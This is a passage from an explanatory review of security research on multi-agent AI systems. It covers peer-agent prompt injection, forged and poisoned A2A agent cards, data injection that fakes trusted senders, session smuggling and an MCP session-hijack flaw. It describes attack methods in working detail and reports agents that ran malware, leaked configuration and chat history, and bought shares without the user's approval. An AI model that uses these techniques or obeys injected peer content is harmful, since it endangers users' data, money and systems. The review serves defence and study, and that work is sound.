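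The evidence that models trust a peer because it is a peer is weaker than that conclusion suggests. In the user and document conditions, Lupinacci and colleagues surrounded the command with manipulative wording that demanded immediate action or told the model to ignore what it knew. In the peer condition, the second agent received the bare command. A model that refused the first two but accepted the third might have been reacting to the suspicious wording rather than to the sender. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed to test the bare command from a user, and they don't describe doing so.

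The agents' standing instructions also told them to expect commands. In the document condition, for example, the instructions said that retrieved documents might contain commands needed for an operation. The researchers deliberately kept these instructions simple to see how well the models would protect themselves, so a more carefully configured system might do better.

A smaller test in the same paper had the opposite result. The researchers gave agents based on GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash a tool meant only for checking a network connection. The attack worked when the instruction came from a user or a document, but failed when it came through a peer, because the second agent took the network address from the message and left out the attacker's addition. With a tool that had more options, the peer attack worked on all three models, so its success depended on what the second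 agent's tool allowed as well as on the source of the instruction.

Lee and Tiwari tried adding a label to each message to show that it came from another agent. The label alone lowered the attack success rate by 5%, which suggests that the models neither trusted nor distrusted agents much more than users. It was much more effective in combination with other precautions. For instance, the label and an instruction never to modify the user's instructions together brought the success rate down to 3%.

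### Which results need more than one agent

A single agent with the same tools might fall for many of these attacks too. Only the document condition in Lupinacci and colleagues' experiment tests this directly, and 15 of the 18 models ran the malware there without a second agent. With a second agent, the three models that had resisted the document also ran it, and more versions of the attack worked, though the difference in wording may explain part of that increase.

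Lee and Tiwari's comparison shows that copying malicious text from agent to agent helps an attack spread when agents see only part of the history. The theft itself doesn't require several agents, since one that could read web pages, open the personnel file and run code could do all of it after reading one poisoned page. Dividing those tools among three agents should make the theft harder, but the copied text lets the attacker use them together.

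In He and colleagues' experiment, the attacker rewrites what one agent reads. The same attack would probably also work on an agent working alone, but the other agents determine how far the damage spreads. Agents in a chain mostly passed it on, while agents in an open discussion sometimes stopped it, so adding agents can also make a system safer. The researchers did not test the attack on a single agent, so the size of either effect is unknown.

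In the comparisons by Triedman and colleagues, fake error messages succeeded 45–64% of the time, while older injection texts almost never worked. The comparisons don't show that several agents are more vulnerable than one, because the number of agents stayed the same. A single agent that could both read and run files might act on the same error message. The attack also didn't always depend on an orchestrator choosing the wrong agent. In one AutoGen set-up, the agents acted in a fixed order, and the reported success rate was still 58%.

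The logs are that paper's better evidence for a multi-agent effect. They show that one agent's warning or refusal didn't stop another from acting. A warning can be lost when one agent hands work to another. A single agent that had written the warning would still have it in its context, though it might ignore it. In Lupinacci and colleagues' user condition, five models recognised the command as malicious and ran it anyway.

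The models in all four experiments date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the current version of Lupinacci and colleagues' paper still reports on the same 18 models. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about agents built on 2026 models. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) bring the earlier results together in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, but do not repeat the experiments. They also warn that a failure in a multi-agent system is easily mistaken for one caused by the interaction between agents, and they list isolating such effects as an open problem.

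### The peer agent as a possible attacker

Researchers had put malicious agents into groups before 2025. In studies from 2024 cited by He and colleagues, one agent tried to persuade the others in a debate or disrupted their work. According to Lee and Tiwari, most research on the safety of such groups had dealt with errors and noise in the agents' behaviour. The attacks of 2025 could end with an attacker's program running on the user's computer, which made messages from other agents a security problem. In Lupinacci and colleagues' peer condition, the user could receive the right answer to a question while the malware started in the background.

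Most of the agents in these experiments started out honest, and an attacker then misled them or changed their messages. Only Lee and Tiwari's simulated towns started with a compromised agent. The difference matters little to the receiving agent, because a harmful request can look the same whether its sender is hostile or has been fooled. But an agent that is hostile from the start has an advantage, because it can adapt its messages to the replies it gets.

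Yang and colleagues now list a participating agent as one of four positions from which an attack can start, alongside an outsider, an authorised user and someone who controls shared infrastructure such as a message router. For the expense assistant, this means that the rate agent's replies, like a stranger's invoice, are a possible source of attack. The assistant can use the exchange rate in a reply but has no good reason to obey a payment instruction in it, whether the reply comes from the data firm's own agent or from an impostor with a false agent card.

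## From April 2025: impersonation of one agent by another

In the experiments of 2024 and 2025, one team of researchers set up all the agents in a system, so no agent had to work out who the others were. After A2A arrived in April 2025, agents from different companies had to choose each other, largely from agent cards that each agent's operator writes. In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, a review of 85 papers, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) list impersonation among the channels of attack that open up when several agents work together.

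Version 1.0 of the standard gives the card 14 fields, eight of them required. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) points out that the name, description and skills are free text, which the client's model reads when choosing an agent. A client can check that a card has the right form, but the standard gives no guidance on whether to believe it. Lotfi and colleagues also found this gap in their formal analysis.

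An attacker can cheaply register a domain and publish a false card there without breaking into anything. Breaking into a real provider's domain and replacing its card takes more work, but the attacker then benefits from any vetting that clients have already done.

### Lookalike cards

In the month A2A was released, *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (Habler, Huang and colleagues, 2025) listed forged agent cards among the threats to the protocol. The attacker registers a misspelling of the real domain and publishes a card there at the standard path. A client that trusts the card sends its tasks, and any data in them, to the attacker's server.

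They also describe an attacker who leaves the card unchanged and tampers with the domain name system, so that traffic for the real address goes to a fake server. The TLS certificate check should stop this, because the fake server has no valid certificate for the real domain. The check doesn't stop an attacker who uses the misspelled domain, because the attacker can get a valid certificate for it.

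There is little evidence on how often a lookalike card would work. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) cites another work's figure of up to 70% success for spoofing during discovery, but that figure concerns peer-to-peer discovery in general. The risk is probably greatest when the expense assistant searches a registry, where its model may have only two similar names and descriptions to compare.

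### Exaggerated skills

An agent can also get work under its own name by overstating its abilities. *Agent In the Middle*, a post by a consultant on the SpiderLabs team at the security company LevelBlue, demonstrates this with a currency conversion much like the expense assistant's.

The consultant set up a host agent and four dummy agents on one computer. One repeated the user's words, one reported the weather, one converted currencies, and the fourth was the rogue. Its card described it as very good at everything and as the agent the host should always pick. When the consultant asked for the value of a pound in dollars, the host's model identified the currency converter as the direct match in its reasoning. It still chose the rogue, and the reasons it gave were the rogue's versatility and claim to priority.

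The demonstration was a single staged run with fixed replies, so it gives no success rate. The rogue agent's card combined exaggerated claims with an instruction, and the model's reasoning mentioned both, so the demonstration can't show whether exaggeration alone would have been enough. A host that assigns tasks from a routing table written by its developer would not have used the description.

The consultant had in mind an attacker who has already broken into one minor agent in a company's system and wants more traffic to pass through it. The name "agent in the middle" refers to the man-in-the-middle attack on networks, although the rogue agent replaces the legitimate one instead of sitting between it and the client. The attack fits the definition of impersonation only loosely, since the rogue agent never claims to be the currency converter.

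Once the host chooses the rogue agent, that agent receives whatever the host sends and can return false results. LevelBlue suggests that an attacker might alter an exchange rate only slightly, to avoid suspicion. The expense assistant would then pay the wrong amount on every foreign invoice, but each payment would look normal.

### Instructions in a card's description

The LevelBlue attacker gets no data until the host chooses the rogue agent. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning*, from March 2026, describes an attack that takes effect while the host is still planning. Keysight simulated a host agent that books hotels through remote agents. The host fetches and stores the remote agents' cards before any user makes a request, and one card's description contains hidden instructions.

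A user then requests a booking and supplies a name, a destination, dates and payment card details. The host puts the request, all the stored agent cards and a list of its tools into one prompt and asks its model for a plan. The poisoned description leads the model to send the full booking to an outside address before delegating the task to the hotel agent as usual. The user could therefore receive a normal confirmation after the attacker has the payment details.

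The attack depends on the host's software trusting both the description, which it passes to the model as information about a service, and the model's plan, which it carries out because every step uses an approved tool. One of those tools could send data to any web address. The expense assistant has no such tool, so a poisoned card couldn't make it do quite the same thing, but could still influence what the assistant pays or what it tells the rate agent.

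Since the prompt contains every stored card, an attacker might not need the host to choose the poisoned agent. Keysight's simulation didn't test this, because the poisoned card belonged to the hotel agent itself. Keysight sells a product that runs simulated attacks of this kind, and the company reports no success rate. Some support comes from a 2026 experiment by Deshmukh and colleagues, cited by Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, in which manipulated cards redirected orchestrators to an attacker's address.

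### What a signature on a card proves

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the text of a card. For the expense assistant, this helps most if someone breaks into the data firm's web server and replaces the rate agent's card. Without the firm's signing key, the intruder can't produce a valid signature for the new text. But signatures are optional in A2A, so the intruder could publish an unsigned card. The assistant benefits only if it rejects any card for the rate agent that lacks a valid signature from the data firm.

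An impostor can sign a lookalike card with its own key. To detect this, the company must already know which key belongs to the data firm, perhaps from their contract. If the assistant accepts any valid signature, it will accept the impostor's card, because a valid signature shows only that the holder of the key signed the card.

A card signed with the right key can still contain false or malicious text. The data firm might claim more accurate rates than it has, or a dishonest employee might add instructions to the description before the firm signs it. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues therefore treat proving a card's origin and assessing its text as separate checks. The signature also doesn't show how the rate agent behaves later. An intruder could take over the agent after the firm has correctly signed an honest card.

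### Ten manipulations and 310 public cards

The study by Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, from November 2026, is the most detailed so far of what an attacker can do with a card's text. It sorts ten manipulations by their purpose:

| Purpose | Manipulation | What the card contains |
|---|---|---|
| Influence the choice of agent | Indirect injection | Direct orders to the orchestrator |
| | Ranking manipulation | Superlatives, comparisons or unsupported performance figures |
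| | Evaluator manipulation | Text meant to sway an automated security checker |
| Misrepresent abilities | Skill deception | A skill that differs from what the agent really does |
| | Skill chaining | Skills that look harmless separately but give excessive power together |
| | Out-of-context skills | Skills unrelated to the agent's stated purpose, such as a weather agent that trades cryptocurrency |
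| Avoid detection | Unicode tricks | Lookalike characters or unusual encodings that disguise text |
| | Context pollution | A mass of harmless text around the malicious part |
| | URL pivot | An address that leads somewhere other than it appears to |
| | Metadata gaps | Missing or contradictory fields that hinder checking |

LevelBlue's rogue card combines indirect injection and ranking manipulation. Eight of the ten also apply directly to MCP, because an MCP server describes its tools in free text that a model reads.

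The researchers probed 36.1 million domains from a March 2026 web crawl to find out what real cards look like. They found 310 valid cards, or about one per 116,000 domains. The probe could find only cards that anyone can fetch from a public website, so the count is little help in estimating how many agents companies use privately.

Two people independently labelled all 310 cards. They agreed on 300 and settled the other ten by discussion. The final labels were 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. They judged only the cards' text, so a benign label doesn't mean that the agent behaves well.

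The paper includes part of one card, for an agent that deals with cryptocurrency. Its marketing description includes the claim that the agent should be the top recommendation for this kind of work. This is an attempt to influence an orchestrator's choice, but it looks more like aggressive advertising than an attempt to steal data. The survey did not find widespread poisoning of cards, though attackers had little reason to write poisoned cards when so few public cards existed.

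### SecCard

The same researchers built SecCard, a checker that examines a card before an orchestrator acts on it. It first confirms that the required fields are present. It then uses fixed rules to check for warning signs such as hidden characters, suspicious addresses and unsupported superlatives, and adds up a severity score. Separately, a language model reads the main text fields and labels the card benign, suspicious or malicious. The model has no tools or memory, so an injection that misleads it can't make it take any action.

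The researchers tried nine models as the judge. For their main test they took 60 benign cards from the public collection and made ten altered versions of each, one for every manipulation in the list. They kept the originals as controls. They also ran the judges on the full public collection, counting its 28 suspicious and malicious cards as untrusted. Six of the nine judges performed as follows:

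| Judge | Altered cards caught (of 600) | Controls wrongly flagged (of 60) | Untrusted public cards caught (of 28) | Benign public cards wrongly flagged (of 282) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 1.7% | 89.3% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 92.3% | 6.7% | 100% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.0% | 5.0% | 96.4% | 25.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.0% | 15.0% | 100% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 68.8% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 0.7% |
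| Mistral Nemo 12B | 33.7% | 5.0% | 96.4% | 14.9% |

GPT-5.5 was the best judge overall, but more than a third of its warnings on public cards were false. Its percentages correspond to 25 untrusted cards caught and 14 benign ones flagged. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 untrusted cards but also flagged 129 benign ones. A company that blocked every card Haiku flagged would lose nearly half of its legitimate suppliers.

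Several judges made far more mistakes on the public collection than on the controls. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, flagged 5.0% of the controls but 25.9% of all benign public cards. The researchers say they drew the 60 controls at random from those same cards, so the rates should be similar, and a gap this large is very unlikely to be chance. They don't explain it. Until someone does, GPT-5.5's 5.0% error rate on public cards is a safer guide than the 1.7% in the paper's abstract.

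The judges differed most on subtle manipulations. On the altered cards, GPT-5.5 caught every case of ranking manipulation, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 75% and the small open model Phi-4 caught 17%. On another 260 cards that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from scratch, the share caught ranged from 25.8% for Mistral Nemo to 92.3% for GPT-5.5.

These tests measure whether a judge flags a card, and the researchers did not check how many of the missed cards would have fooled an orchestrator. They also prepared the cards in advance. An attacker who could run the same judge privately and revise a card until it passed would probably evade detection more often.

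### A false identity inside a message

Even when a client has chosen the right agent, the messages it reads can contain false claims about who wrote them. In the simplest case, the writer claims to be the user or a manager. AgentDojo's most effective attack text was written to look like a note from the user, and a later test suite, TAMAS, also includes impersonation attacks. Developers now train models to distrust instructions that appear in the material they read.

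*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) describes an attack that needs no such instruction. When an agent opens an email, its email tool returns several fields. The email service fills in the sender's address, so the agent has reason to trust it, but anyone can write the body. The model receives both in a single text, where punctuation marks the end of one field and the start of the next.

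In agent data injection, the attacker imitates that punctuation inside the body and adds what looks like a second email from someone else. The tool still treats all of it as the body of one email, but the model may read it as two emails, the second from a trusted sender. The imitation doesn't have to be exact, because a model infers the structure of a text instead of applying strict rules as an ordinary program would.

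Choi and colleagues express the difference from ordinary injection in a formula. Let I be the instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text, which always arrives as part of U. The sign ≈ means that the model produces almost the same output in both cases:

instruction injection: model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I + A, T, U)

data injection: model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U)

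Suppose an employee tells the expense assistant to pay any invoice that the finance manager has approved by email. A fraudster emails an invoice with a forged approval in the same message, laid out like a separate email from the manager. The assistant follows the employee's instruction and pays. Certificates and access tokens don't prevent this, because the email did come through the company's mail system and the assistant is allowed to pay.

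Choi and colleagues demonstrated the attack on commercial products. ChatGPT and Claude misidentified the sender of an email. Claude Code, connected to the workplace chat service Slack, attributed an ordinary member's message to the channel's administrator. Three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) read a comment that a stranger had posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They accepted it as a fix from the project's maintainer and ran the command in it.

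The attacker can also forge the record of what the agent has done. In one demonstration, a contributor submitted malicious code with a description that imitated the result of a code review step and showed a fake, harmless version of the code. The coding agents concluded that they had already looked at the code, judged the fake version harmless and merged the real one. In another, a product review contained a fake button with the same number as the real "Buy Now" button, and browser agents clicked it. The attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas because it labels buttons with random identifiers that an attacker can't predict.

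Most of these products ask the user before taking a risky step, but the request for approval can repeat the false information. Claude Code, for example, described the stranger's command as one suggested by the maintainer, which gives the user little reason to refuse.

The researchers also measured how often six models released in 2025 by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accepted forged data. The attack worked in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases with data such as emails, calendar entries and GitHub comments, and in 33.3% to 100% with web pages. Complete forged records succeeded much more often than stray false fields, which worked in 11.8% to 20.0% of cases.

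They then added 108 data injection attacks, which use forged records, to AgentDojo and ran them against an agent based on GPT-5.2. Without any extra defence, 49.1% succeeded, compared with 0.2% of the suite's 935 instruction injections. The contrast may be exaggerated, because the researchers wrote the data attacks themselves but took the instruction attacks from the existing suite. CAISI's exercise showed that new attack text can make a large difference, so newly written instruction attacks might also succeed more than 0.2% of the time.

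Defences built to spot instructions had little effect. One such filter detected none of the 108 attacks. A strict version of CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from, stopped them all, but the agent then completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, down from 86.5%. Adding random tags to field names reduced the attacks' success rate to 28.7% and made the agent only slightly less useful.

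The attacker has to know how the agent structures its data. For some products, Choi and colleagues could find this in the source code or the agent's visible output, and for cloud services they got the model to reveal it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports. Choi told The Hacker News that his team had not heard of any fix, released or planned, and the publication found no public report of anyone using the attack against real targets.

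All the forged records in these demonstrations came from emails, chat messages and web pages. Choi and colleagues did not test messages between agents. But replies from remote agents also reach the client's model as structured text, so a hostile rate agent could presumably forge an approval in the same way.

### Bots that pose as AI agents

News reports also use "agent impersonation" for a different practice, in which an ordinary bot visits a website under the name of a well-known AI agent to get past the site's access rules. A program that requests a web page normally includes a line of text identifying itself, and it can put any name there. Neither the bot nor the website has to use a language model.

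Most figures on this come from companies that sell protection against bots. One such company, Cequence, counted 414,210 visits to an online marketplace in a week of October 2026 that used the name of a popular consumer agent. According to Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, attackers were testing stolen passwords in bulk, and every visit went to the sign-in page and failed. There were about one and a half times as many of these fake visits as genuine agent visits in Cequence's sample from five industries, which had 281,627. The comparison is between one attack on one site and a sample from Cequence's own customers, so it can't show what share of agent traffic on the web is fake.

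Cequence also tracked bots that used agents' names while searching for passwords and configuration files. Their visits rose from fewer than 30 a day in May to about 1,450 a day in mid-October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets*. Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* reports about 6.3 million such requests on Fastly's own network in a single day. Around 1,600 addresses, almost all at one cloud provider, sent 94% of those requests, so a single campaign can dominate these counts.

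Genuine agents can also disguise themselves. Cequence found a personal agent that presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser while it checked bills and filled shopping carts at a telecom company. The release of a new browser version exposed it, because nearly all of its traffic switched within about 48 hours, while human customers took two weeks. Another vendor, Arkose Labs, found no verified identity in 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions between July and September (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*), so a website that blocked every unverified agent would turn away nearly all the legitimate ones.

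Fastly catches impostors by checking whether a request comes from a network address that belongs to the company it names. This works for large AI companies that publish their address ranges. The data firm's rate agent probably couldn't check an expense assistant on rented cloud servers this way, because many other customers use the same range of addresses. It would have to rely on the assistant's login credential.

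## Late 2025: session smuggling between agents

A login or a signed card can help the expense assistant confirm that it has reached the data firm's rate agent, but the assistant still has to judge every message in the conversation that follows. In October 2025, two companies published attacks on this later stage. JFrog, which sells tools for managing and securing software packages, reported a flaw that let outsiders put messages into other people's MCP sessions. Eleven days later, Palo Alto Networks showed how a remote agent could misuse a session that its client had opened with it.

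### Two older attacks on the web

Both attacks resemble older ones on websites. A large site often has a front server that checks requests from the public and a back server that processes them. The front server forwards many visitors' requests over one shared connection, so the back server must determine where each request ends. In request smuggling, an attacker writes a request whose length the two servers calculate differently. The front server forwards it as one harmless request, but the back server calculates an earlier end and treats the remainder as a new request, which the front server never checked.

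Session hijacking exploits the way a website keeps visitors logged in. After a login, the site gives the browser a session identifier, and the browser sends it back with each later request. Anyone who steals or guesses the identifier can act as that visitor until the session ends.

Palo Alto Networks does not mention request smuggling in its account, but agent session smuggling resembles it. In both attacks, extra material travels through a channel that the receiver already trusts, and an earlier check doesn't cover it. Request smuggling usually targets a server, while in agent session smuggling the remote agent acts as the server and attacks its client.

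Request smuggling works because two programs parse the same text by different rules, and developers can stop it by making both follow the same rule. Agent session smuggling doesn't depend on such a mismatch, since the two agents agree on where every message begins and ends. The client's model has to determine whether a message belongs to the task, which it does by interpreting the text.

A 2026 change to MCP illustrates the difference. A client that calls a tool over the web now has to repeat the tool's name in a header outside the message, so that a gateway can route the request without reading the message. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri of Akamai, which sells protection against such attacks, warn in *The New MCP Specification* that an attacker could put conflicting values in the two places, so that the gateway and the server interpret the same request differently. The notes on the new version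 (Model Context Protocol, 2026) require servers to reject any request in which the two values differ. Software can enforce that rule by comparing the values, but no such comparison can determine whether a question about the client's tools belongs to a request for market news.

The forged emails that Choi and colleagues tested fall in between, because the email tool and the model place a boundary differently, but the model has no fixed parsing rule for a developer to correct.

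### How a remote agent adds turns

Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, published its account of the attack on 31 October 2025. The attack begins when the client agent opens a session with an ordinary request. While working on it, the remote agent sends the client messages that ask for information or give instructions, and the client responds. The remote agent then returns the result the client asked for.

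Delivering the expected result makes the attack harder to notice, because a missing answer would give the client agent or the user a reason to investigate. The user sees only the original question and the client agent's final answer. The researchers could show the exchanges in between because they used a developer interface that displays every internal action.

The client agent's decision to ask the remote agent for this piece of work was sound. Each extra message calls for a new decision about whether the work requires what the remote agent is now requesting. The attack succeeds if the client's model treats its first decision as approval for the later requests. Palo Alto Networks therefore does not describe the attack as a vulnerability in A2A, and expects the same problem with any protocol that lets agents remember earlier messages and take several turns.

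### The financial assistant

According to the Japanese edition of the account, Unit 42's *AIエージェントが暴走するとき* (2025), the researchers adapted two sample agents from Google's Agent Development Kit and connected them through A2A. The client was a financial assistant running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its four tools let it read the user's portfolio, read the user's profile, buy shares and sell shares. The remote agent was a research assistant meant to find and summarise company news. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, and its only tool was Google search.

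In the first demonstration, the research assistant tried to obtain the financial assistant's chat history, standing instructions, list of tools and tool schemas, which describe the inputs each tool takes. The user asked to see the investment portfolio and profile, then asked for a briefing on AI market news. The financial assistant passed the news request to the research assistant.

The research assistant replied with seemingly harmless questions to clarify the request. In answering them, the financial assistant gradually revealed its configuration and the user's earlier conversation. Its log has 17 entries from these unrequested exchanges between the original request and the final briefing. Afterwards, the research assistant's log contained the tool schemas and the entire session history, which probably included the portfolio and profile the user had just called up.

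The second demonstration used the same two agents and another request for news. This time the research assistant sent additional processing requirements unrelated to the user's request. Before receiving the news summary, the financial assistant took four extra actions and, as a result, bought 10 shares without asking the user. The researchers assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had, either from public information or from an attack like the first one.

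The research assistant could search the web but had no authority to trade, so the purchase is also a case of capability escalation. In the first demonstration, the financial assistant revealed too much information but didn't use any tool it wasn't supposed to use.

### Limits of the two demonstrations

Unit 42 staged both cases with agents it had set up itself, and reported neither a success rate nor a number of attempts. The demonstrations show that the attack can work on one client agent built from sample code, but not how often it would work or whether it would work on a product whose developers had added their own restrictions. Unit 42 had not seen the attack in real use when it published. The company sells products meant to detect such attacks, but it described the set-up and the logs in enough detail for others to check the idea.

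The researchers also didn't compare the attack with a simpler one. The research assistant might have triggered the share purchase with one instruction in its news summary, which would be an ordinary indirect prompt injection. To find out what the extra turns contributed, the researchers would have needed to run the same request both ways many times. The disclosure is stronger evidence that a conversation helps the attacker, because the questions extracted the information bit by bit.

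Palo Alto Networks cites the experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues as evidence that agents often trust their peers by default, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of who sent the message. A remote agent may succeed because its questions look reasonable, regardless of who asks them.

It is unclear whether anyone has since repeated the two demonstrations and measured a success rate, but later work covers related attacks. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) lists messages injected mid-conversation as a threat and notes that agents further along inherit the polluted context. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that injection through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time in a six-agent system. In the same system, malicious instructions in data returned by an outside service succeeded 44% of the time against the agent that handled code. The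 31% figure covers four kinds of attack on messages within one system, so it doesn't estimate how often a remote agent would succeed by repeatedly asking its client questions.

### The four claimed properties

Palo Alto Networks says the attack is strong because it is stateful, takes place over many turns, adapts to the victim and stays invisible to the user.

A stateful agent remembers the conversation, and A2A supports this with a context identifier. But a hostile operator can keep its own records without the protocol's help, so the client's memory probably matters more. If the client's model reads each new question together with the earlier friendly exchange, a request that would look strange on its own may seem like a natural next step.

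An attacker with many turns can split a suspicious request into small ones. As evidence, Palo Alto Networks cites a study in which people talked models into breaking their rules over several turns. The results may well carry over to conversations between agents, but the study used human testers rather than an automated remote agent, and the financial assistant demonstrations did not compare the two.

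An adaptive attacker can use what it has just learned, which AgentDojo's prewritten attacks can't do. The research assistant ran on a language model, so it could in principle write each question in response to the last answer. The account doesn't separate what the model worked out from what the researchers told it to do, so it's unclear how much adaptation the attack needed.

Whether end users can detect the extra instructions depends on the interface, although the company calls them undetectable. A product could show the exchanges as they happen. The financial assistant's log also recorded every exchange, so the operator could have found the instructions by checking it. The share purchase would have appeared in the user's portfolio, but a leaked conversation leaves the user no such trace.

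### Whether MCP is less exposed

Palo Alto Networks claims that session smuggling uses A2A in ways "that are not possible in MCP". Its reasons are that MCP servers generally handle each tool call separately, without keeping a history, and that they typically run fixed program code instead of a model, so they can't improvise.

This describes many servers fairly but goes too far as a statement about the protocol. A currency tool that takes a date and returns a number has little opportunity for an extended exchange. But Model Context Protocol (2026), which released a new version on 28 July 2026, described the earlier protocol as "bidirectional" and "stateful". *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* (Vaswani, 2026) explains more precisely that, under the November 2025 version, client and server had to exchange opening messages, but a developer could choose whether the server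 issued a session identifier and stored anything about the client.

MCP servers could also request information from the user, or text from the client's model, while a tool call was in progress. The protocol also allows developers to run a language model behind a tool. Even without those requests, a hostile server could return a question as the result of a tool call, and the client's model might then call the tool again with the answer.

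The two standards therefore differ in degree. A2A is designed for communication with agents that may need several turns, so a client has less reason to treat a long exchange as odd. Most MCP clients expect a tool to return a result, so a tool that began asking about the user's other invoices would stand out more, at least to a person.

### The session flaw that JFrog reported

Eleven days before Unit 42's account appeared, JFrog reported a flaw in oatpp-mcp, an add-on that connects programs built on the Oat++ web framework to MCP. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-6515 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. JFrog's *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025) calls the attack "prompt hijacking".

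The affected server gives each client a session identifier and uses it to decide where to send replies. The identifier should be unique and impossible to guess, but in oatpp-mcp it was neither, so the server could give a new client an identifier that an outsider already knew. If the outsider then sent a request with that identifier, the server would process it as the client's own and send the reply to the client.

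JFrog demonstrated this with a Claude client connected to a test server that recommended software packages. The user asked for an image-processing package. The attacker, from outside the session, got the server to send a different recommendation, and Claude showed it to the user and dropped the real reply. A developer who followed the advice could have installed malicious code.

In this attack, the client is connected to a legitimate server, but the server mistakes an attacker's request for the client's. The client then accepts the reply because it arrives from that server over the expected connection. A client can check that a reply matches a request it sent, but JFrog found that this helps little when the client numbers its requests in a simple sequence.

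The flaw affected one implementation, and an attacker needed network access to a server that used an older method of sending replies over the web. JFrog's formal advisory, *JFSA-2025-001494691* (2025), rates the flaw as medium severity, at 6.8 out of 10. The entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which recorded no known exploitation on the day of publication. The developers had broken an existing rule in the MCP specification, which required unique and secure identifiers for the newer method of sending replies.

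The risk extended beyond oatpp-mcp. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) describes two attacks that start with a stolen or guessed session identifier. In one, an attacker places a malicious event in a queue that several servers share, and the client's server delivers it to the client. In the other, the attacker uses the identifier to impersonate the client when calling the server. The guidance forbids servers from treating a session identifier as proof of identity and recommends tying it to the user's verified login.

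JFrog's finding weakens the claim that MCP is safer because it has no sessions, since some MCP servers did have sessions and an outsider could enter them. It doesn't contradict Palo Alto Networks' more specific point, because the outsider wasn't holding a conversation with the client. But an outsider's message can still reach a client through a server that never sends the client questions.

### MCP after July 2026

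The July 2026 version removed both the opening exchange and the session identifier. Each request now carries the information the server needs to handle it, so any copy of the server can answer. The main reason for the change was to make large services easier to run, but Zavodchik and colleagues note that it also ends session hijacking at the protocol level. Servers on the older version still use sessions, and developers who relied on session identifiers have to rewrite part of their software to upgrade.

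Many applications still have to remember things between requests, such as which basket a customer of a shopping tool is filling. Under the new version, the server creates an explicit handle, such as a basket number, and the client's model passes it back with each later call. An outsider who guesses the handle may be able to open someone else's basket. The Model Context Protocol's draft security guidance calls this state handle hijacking, and again tells developers to use random values and check that each one belongs to the caller.

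For a related reason, the designers removed a function from the core protocol that had let a client list its long-running tasks. Without sessions, the protocol had no safe way to limit the list to the requesting client's own tasks.

Handles also have a weakness that the old session identifiers mostly did not. The software managed those identifiers out of the model's sight, but the model reads a handle and decides where to send it, so an injected instruction could presumably lead the model to send the handle to the wrong place. Model Context Protocol presents the model's access to handles as an advantage, because the model can carry a handle from one tool to another.

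A hostile server can still request more input. When a tool needs a confirmation or a missing detail, the server now returns a result that requests it, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. This closely resembles the interrupted task in A2A. The new version requires servers to make such requests only while processing a call from the client, a limit that earlier versions only recommended.

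The limit stops a server from contacting a user unprompted, but it would not have stopped the research assistant. In both demonstrations, that agent sent its extra messages while handling a real request, which the limit permits. The messages were illegitimate because of their content.

### A hostile peer and an outsider

The attacks by Unit 42 and JFrog both add messages that a session's purpose does not require, but different trust decisions fail in each.

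| | Hostile peer | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the session | The client chose it as the other party | None |
| What the attacker needs | A client that connects to it | A session identifier or handle, and a server that accepts it from a stranger |
| Decision that fails | Whether a message belongs to the task | Whether the sender belongs to the session |
| Example | The financial assistant | CVE-2025-6515 |

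Ordinary software can usually keep an outsider out of a session by checking the login on every request and confirming that the session belongs to the caller. These checks give the same answer each time. If the rate agent's server does this properly, a stranger who learns the expense assistant's session identifier gains nothing from it. The same problem exists in A2A, where researchers in 2026 described how one client could enter another's context. The flaws they found that year also included forged session events.

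A hostile peer passes all of those checks because it is the party it claims to be. Only the content of its messages can reveal that it is hostile, and some requests are hard to judge. The rate agent might reasonably ask for the invoice date, and perhaps for the amount if the provider charges different rates for large sums. A request for the supplier's name is harder to justify, although the provider could claim to need it for sanctions screening.

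Some published lists of risks group the two forms together. Pillar Security's *Agent Session Smuggling and A2A Identity Impersonation* puts session smuggling under the same heading as acting under a false identity, and gives the example of an attacker who acts as a privileged user. That description fits many outsiders, who succeed because a server mistakes them for someone else, but not the research assistant, which got the financial assistant to buy shares without pretending to be anyone else.

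## Late 2025: unauthorised capability escalation through other agents

Attackers were misusing the authority of ordinary programs in the same way long before the research assistant got another agent to buy shares. Hardy named the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), after an incident with a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into a form a computer can run.

### The compiler and the billing file

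The incident took place in the 1970s at Tymshare, which rented out time on its computers. Hardy calls his account nearly true, with inessential details changed. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded which features of the programming language people used. It kept these statistics in its home directory, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write to files there.

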